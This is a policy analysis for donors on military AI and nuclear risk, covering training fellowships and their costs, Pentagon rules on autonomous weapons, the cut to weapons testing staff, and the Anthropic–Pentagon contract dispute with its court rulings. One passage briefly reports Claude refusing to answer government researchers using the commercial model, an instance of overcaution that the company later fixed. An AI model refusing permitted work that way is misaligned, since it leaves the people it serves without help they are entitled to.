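Teaching nuclear specialists about AI is far cheaper than training new specialists. In December 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York gave the Institute for Security and Technology $400,000 for an "AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator", which takes 25 to 30 mid-career professionals in each of two years, at about $6,700 to $8,000 per person. Participants visit Silicon Valley to learn how developers build and test AI systems and, according to Carnegie, also do research projects with mentors.

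The accelerator was also quick to set up. Applications opened in February, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026), and in April the institute named 26 participants from more than 100 applicants.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) lists the participants' employers. Fourteen work for the US armed forces or federal departments, and four for nuclear weapons laboratories or plants. Only four come from universities, non-profits or philanthropy, even though Carnegie gave that group's lack of technical knowledge as its reason for the grant. The institute may still have chosen well, because officials can apply what they learn to their jobs immediately. One participant works at the State Department's risk reduction centre,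 which would be a natural place to handle a message about an AI accident.

The Arms Control Negotiation Academy (ACONA) offers a 12-month course for rising practitioners, according to Grantable's *Arms Control Negotiation Academy (ACONA) Fellowship Grant*. A $100,000 grant from Founders Pledge adds material on advanced AI to the course and pays for a research group, policy briefings and a conference in Reykjavik. If the new material served 20 people a year for five years, it would cost at most $1,000 per person. However, Founders Pledge describes the content as AI safety and arms control for AI, so a donor should ask how much of it concerns early warning or autonomous weapons.

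Courses that teach AI researchers how armed forces make decisions seem to be rare. The closest example is probably MATS, where a Longview grantmaker supervises research fellows interested in AI and nuclear weapons. A short course for engineers might cost about as much as the accelerator, and it could help them spot untested military uses of their own company's models.

| Form of support | Cost per person | Time before it can help | Where people end up | Source |
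|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon placement | At least $128,000 a year for a senior fellow | Months | Over 90% of alumni in policy or government | Grantable, Binghamton University |
| Two-year postdoctoral post | About $138,000 | Years | Unknown | Consortium's sample budget |
| AI course for nuclear specialists | $6,700 to $8,000 | Months | Already in the field | Carnegie Corporation of New York |
| Military course for AI researchers | Unknown | Probably months | Unknown | – |

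### Do fellowships change anything?

Programmes usually judge themselves by how many alumni stay in the field, but this overstates their effect because some alumni would have entered government anyway. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every Horizon fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service. The more recent notice from Binghamton University gives the figure as over 90%. Suppose that ten fellowships cost $1.5 million, nine fellows stay, and six of them would have found similar jobs without the programme. The programme then added three specialists at $500,000 each. The gain is smaller still if a former fellow takes a permanent post that another capable person would have filled.

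Outside consultants regularly evaluated a fellowship for California's government during its first decade, partly to find out whether fellows' technical advice affected legislation. Alberts (2025), one of the programme's founders, reports with four colleagues that 89% of 67 former fellows surveyed said their office had changed course after they corrected a technical misunderstanding. More than half said this happened at least monthly. These answers are more useful than a satisfaction score because they concern specific events, but the fellows were judging their own influence, and Alberts mentions no comparison group.

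The California programme initially selected outstanding scientists, but found that some struggled with fast work on unfamiliar subjects and with taking direction from politicians. It now ranks scientific ability last among its five selection criteria. A military AI fellowship that recruits by publication record would probably have the same problem.

The evaluation of the AAAS fellows at USAID is weaker. It covers 133 fellows between 2018 and 2022 and relies on the fellows' own reports, supervisors' ratings and short site visits, in which a programme manager spoke to each supervisor alone for 10 to 15 minutes. The administration closed USAID in 2025, so much of what the fellows improved there has probably been lost. IREX's *Fellowship Alumni Network Study* calls research on the changes made by fellowship alumni "scant".

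A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 90% of Horizon's 35 new fellows were working in government three years later, against 60% of the 35 best rejected applicants, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance. Surveying both groups would cost far less than one fellowship, and a donor could make the survey a condition of the next grant.

### Is money or people the tighter limit?

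If few people can do the research, extra grants will mostly raise their pay. Suppose 40 people can study AI and nuclear risk well, each earning $200,000 a year, and a donor adds $2 million to the $8 million that others already spend. If nobody else can do the work, salaries rise by a quarter and output stays the same. If each 1% rise in pay attracts 1% more people, the $2 million adds fewer than five researchers, so each extra researcher costs the donor over $400,000.

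Suppose instead that the donor spends $80,000 on retraining ten nuclear experts, and five of them move into research on military AI risk at the old salary. The donor gets five extra researchers for $1.08 million in the first year. These figures are invented. A short course will not turn everyone into an expert, and the five would leave nuclear work that may matter as much. Even so, retraining looks like a good first use of money wherever experienced people are scarce.

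There seem to be plenty of beginners. The University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy (2026) chose 15 fellows from nearly 800 applicants for a general policy programme aimed at science graduates. According to Longterm Wiki (2026), an AI policy fellowship in Washington had 29 places for more than 5,600 applicants in 2025, although the site's own check only partly confirmed this. Many applicants will have been unsuitable, but if even 5% were good enough, the programme turned away about 250 capable people. The limit at this level is the number of paid places, which funding can increase.

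A one-year fellowship cannot prepare a graduate to run a wargame for admirals or persuade a Chinese general to attend a dialogue. The teams that won Carnegie Corporation of New York's seven research grants on new technology and nuclear risk probably need some of the same few senior experts. Funders could ease this shortage by adding a junior post to each research grant, so that an assistant learns the work from someone who can already do it. At the Consortium's sample rates, an assistant costs about $69,000 a year, which would add 17% to the cost of a $400,000 project.

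Funders have been slow to treat the supply of specialists as the limiting factor. The Consortium's first call for proposals listed "next-generation capacity building" as one of five priorities, according to ASEEES (2025), but none of the eight winning projects that Carnegie helped to fund is mainly a training programme. Carnegie instead supported training through its own grants, including $320,000 for the Scoville Fellowship.

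### Weapons work and donors' influence

Some trainees already build the systems that worry the donor, and others will later. Some members of the accelerator's first cohort have led nuclear modernisation programmes, while others evaluate missile crews and are exploring how to use AI in operations. Learning how AI fails might make them more careful, or it might make them confident enough to install it sooner. The donor could ask the institute to find out a year later whether the course had led any participant to delay, restrict or reject a system.

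Defence companies can also hire former fellows by offering more money. A programme could make fellows repay part of their stipend if they join a weapons manufacturer within two years, but this would put off engineers who are already taking a pay cut. Publishing more detail about where alumni work would be simpler. The category "policy and government" currently includes officials who buy autonomous weapons as well as those who negotiate limits on them.

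Private funding of government advisers is a more serious problem. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provided $11.8 million of the $30.1 million Horizon received, according to Grantable. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) reports that Horizon's first funder was also an early backer of OpenAI. Fellows may give honest advice, but legislators deciding how to regulate AI companies have good reason to ask who pays their advisers.

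California's legislators were suspicious at first too, and some told the organisers that they didn't need scientists telling them what to do. The programme kept its selection committee independent of political and special interests, and the state eventually allocated the programme $31.5 million. A fellowship on military AI could also use an independent selection panel. It could ask each host office to pay part of the salary, because an office that refuses to pay even a quarter may have little interest in the fellow's advice.

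## National law, procurement and testing

A country can make its own military AI safer without its rivals' agreement. It can decide which weapons its forces may build, test them properly, put conditions in contracts with suppliers, and have its legislature check the results. If American and Chinese patrol boats were equally likely to fire by mistake, halving the American error rate would cut accidental first shots by a quarter, even if China changed nothing. A national rule also stays in force if relations break down. The main weakness of such a rule is that rival commanders can't see the better software, so it does little to calm their fears.

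### The Pentagon's directive

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense (the Trump administration calls it the Department of War) issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon both before development and before fielding.

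The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. Officials can decide that a person exercises enough judgment by choosing when and where to activate a weapon. Supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive it for other weapons if the military need is urgent. The review also does not cover software that only recommends targets.

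The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. Recent defence acts require it to tell Congress about changes to the directive and about the lethal autonomous weapons it deploys, but Congress would have to pass a new law to reverse a change. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) still described the directive as current policy.

### The "AI-first" strategy

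The directive remains, but the department's priorities have changed. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that calls for adopting AI at "wartime speed" and orders officials to include permission for "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services. One of its headings, quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), reads "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The strategy also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, so safeguards that exist only as policy are less secure.

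The Autonomous Warfare Command, reported in April, is another sign of the new priorities. It could learn how autonomous weapons fail and train people to use them carefully, but it would also have an interest in acquiring more of these weapons. ARI warns that weapons programmes acquire supporters and that forces come to depend on the weapons they have, so limits are easier to impose before a system is in service.

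### Fewer people to test weapons

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. Congress created the office in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's managers would judge whether it works in realistic conditions. Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save $300 million a year. The armed services run their own tests, but a weapon's managers usually want it to pass.

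Finding rare errors takes a lot of testing. Suppose a patrol boat's software falsely detects incoming fire in one encounter out of 10,000. Testers would need about 30,000 realistic encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing the error. If the boat completes 300 trials without a mistake, they can be reasonably confident only that the error rate is below 1%. Most of the testing therefore has to happen in simulations, and independent evaluators have to check that the simulations match real conditions at sea.

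Good results in one place may also be a poor guide to performance in another. According to ARI, Maven's image-recognition software was trained mainly on images of the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it was of little use for monitoring refugee movements in Ukraine until the developers added satellite images from there. People noticed the problem in that case, but they might not notice a similar one in the first hours of a naval crisis.

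### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also set limits on military AI. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model Claude since 2024. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei 2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

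That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. According to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued in emails that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance laws had been written without AI in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

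Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later declared that Anthropic's leaders had described a different arrangement at a meeting in December 2025, in which the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. If that is accurate, the Pentagon had a reasonable objection, because a commander would not want to depend on a company's response during a crisis.

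On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or compromise government systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both dangerous and essential. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

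The formal designation was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) reads it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### Two courts, two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found no sign of such an adversary. She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

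On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the second law covers interference by "any person", and that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's finding only had to be reasonable and did not require hostile intent.

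The appeals court relied partly on two incidents that look minor in the California record. In the first, Claude refused to answer researchers at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the second, Anthropic supposedly objected to a military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

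On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government. Until then, Anthropic's victory in California is of limited use because the government only had to win once (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

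### Contracts as a safeguard

The dispute showed that a supplier's contract is a weak safeguard against a determined customer. Anthropic could not enforce its limits technically, because it could neither see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do nor change or shut down a model already on the Pentagon's systems. If an officer had broken the terms, the company would probably have learned of it from a journalist, if at all.

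Suppliers are also replaceable. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns, and its rival OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. If five companies can do the job, a limit holds only if all five insist on it. Even if each independently had a 50% chance of insisting, the chance that all five would insist would be about 3%.

The appeals court's ruling makes it riskier for suppliers to insist on restrictions. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the government may now be able to use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A smaller company that depends on Pentagon contracts would probably give in much sooner than Anthropic did.

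Anthropic's limits would not have covered most of the strategic risk. They did not address early warning or advice to leaders in a crisis, and they did not rule out Claude's use in targeting. ARI cites press reports that Claude ran inside Maven during the war with Iran.

Leaving such limits to companies also raises a democratic objection. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the military cannot plan properly if a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. A donor can agree and conclude that Congress should set the limits. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department does not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD. If so, a law requiring human involvement should do little to restrict it. For now, "any lawful use" offers little protection, because no American statute bans such weapons.

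### A five-second minimum

ARI proposed such a law in April 2026. The law would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system used lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. Before winning a contract, suppliers would also have to show that their AI met standards for robustness, human oversight and other qualities. They would have to provide a document listing its training data, known faults and unsuitable uses.

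The evidence for a five-second minimum is weak. ARI says that people need at least three seconds to form a minimal picture of a situation and gain little from more than about seven, but one of the two studies it cites is a laboratory experiment on drivers of automated cars. The West Point cadets in the automation-bias experiment had seven or ten seconds and still accepted some bad advice. An officer who spent only five seconds on each target could approve 720 targets an hour.

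ARI's main historical example also fits the proposal badly. After a Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the US Army ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby. A second accident followed when an officer ordered the launchers to be ready, apparently without realising that the system would then fire automatically. Patriot is a defensive system with very little time to react, so the exemption could well cover it. Better training, or a clearer warning on the screen, might have done more.

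The notices to Congress may be the most useful part for reducing strategic risk. An officer can recognize an obvious fishing boat and call off an attack in five seconds, but two governments need hours to work out whether a clash at sea was an accident. If Congress learned that commanders in the Pacific were waiving the rule every week, it could ask why before a crisis. Members already ask such questions after the fact, as when a group of senators, including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, wrote to Hegseth in March 2026 about civilian casualties in Iran.

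The annual defence act would be a suitable place for Congress to adopt ARI's proposal, since it already includes a statement on human control of nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether any bill or defence-budget clause includes the proposal, so a donor should ask ARI for the clause number and the sponsors' names before paying to promote it.

### Do limits help rivals?

The usual objection is that China and Russia will not limit themselves, so American limits will lead to American deaths. The objection is strongest where an enemy jams communications, because a drone that needs a person's approval cannot attack once it loses contact, while a rival's autonomous drone can keep fighting. Even a short wait for approval can matter when both sides are firing.

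ARI replies that unreliable weapons are themselves a military disadvantage. They can shoot down friendly aircraft, as Patriot missiles did, and an enemy can learn to exploit them. In experiments, a few strips of tape made image-recognition software mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. An opponent with a large intelligence service could corrupt training data or find similar ways to fool military software. A force that fields such weapons quickly may give its rival an advantage.

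This reply is convincing for testing, which delays a weapon's arrival but doesn't slow it in battle. It is weaker for a compulsory pause, because the disadvantage comes during the fighting. It also doesn't fully answer the problem of escalation. A weapon that wins more battles by firing at the first ambiguous signal might pass every military test and still be the weapon most likely to start a war. Limiting that behaviour would make the weapon less effective in battle, and supporters of a limit should admit this.

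### China and Britain

The Chinese military does not seem to have published an equivalent of the Pentagon's directive, so outsiders can't compare its rules with American ones. Chinese officers and engineers have written about poor data and unreliable AI, and the Communist Party has its own reasons to dislike weapons that act unpredictably. China plausibly tests its systems seriously, but outsiders can't confirm it. Donors can do little about Chinese rules directly, because a 2017 law puts foreign non-profits under police supervision and bans them from political activities. Paying for technical exchanges on testing methods is more realistic.

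The British government says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, and in 2024 its defence ministry issued detailed internal rules on dependable AI. But a House of Lords committee reported in 2023 that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon, and the government declined to adopt one. Without a definition, it is hard to show that the government has broken its promise. The EU's AI Act wouldn't fill such gaps in member states, because it exempts systems used only for military purposes. National parliaments are therefore the obvious place to press for better rules.

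### What a donor may fund

In the United States, charities known as 501(c)(3) organisations can offer donors a tax deduction but can lobby only within limits. Most can choose a fixed scale, which lets them spend 20% of their first $500,000 of annual spending on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000 and smaller shares after that, with lobbying capped at $1 million a year. A charity that spends $1 million a year can therefore put $175,000 into lobbying, and can use no more than a quarter of that to urge the public to contact legislators. Advocacy groups known as 501(c)(4) organisations, such as ARI, can lobby for their cause without limit, but gifts to them are not deductible.

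A donor who saves 35 cents in tax on each dollar given to charity can give a charity $250,000 at a cost of $162,500. At the same cost, the donor could give an advocacy group only $162,500, because that gift saves no tax. The group would therefore have to achieve about one and a half times as much per dollar to match the charity. Private foundations must pay a heavy tax if they earmark grants for lobbying, but they can give general support to charities that do some lobbying.

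For tax purposes, lobbying means only attempts to influence legislation, so many useful activities do not count. A charity can sue an agency, publish a balanced study of a bill or urge the Pentagon to strengthen its directive. It can also testify if a congressional committee asks in writing. A charity could sensibly work out what tests an autonomous boat should pass, while an advocacy group lobbies Congress to put them in the defence act.

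Funders could support advocacy to restore the testing office. Suppose that a $250,000 grant raised by two percentage points the chance that Congress would restore the 48 lost posts for five years. If each post cost $200,000 a year, a figure assumed for illustration, the total would be $48 million, so the grant would buy $960,000 of testers' time on average, nearly four times its cost. But the office tests everything from ships to radios, so only some of that time would go to AI.

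### Is this work still neglected?

The dispute has made human control of weapons a national issue. The docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse shows that outsiders had filed 12 briefs supporting Anthropic by 17 March, eight days after it sued in Washington. The filers included civil-liberties groups, technology associations, retired officers, former judges and Catholic theologians. A donor would add little by paying for another brief, and Anthropic can afford its own lawyers and lobbyists. The company would also benefit if Congress made its two limits binding on all its competitors, so donors should ask which AI companies, if any, fund the groups they are considering.

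Much of this attention went to free speech and the government's treatment of one company. Duller questions, such as how many trials a weapon needs and who rechecks it after a software update, probably still get much less. No grant identified so far is specifically for national rules. Testing seems the better choice for a new donor, because it can reduce accidents under any administration and doesn't require Congress to settle how much autonomy is acceptable. The main constraint may be finding people who have run weapons tests and are free to criticise them. Some of those who left the Pentagon's testing office in 2025 may be available.
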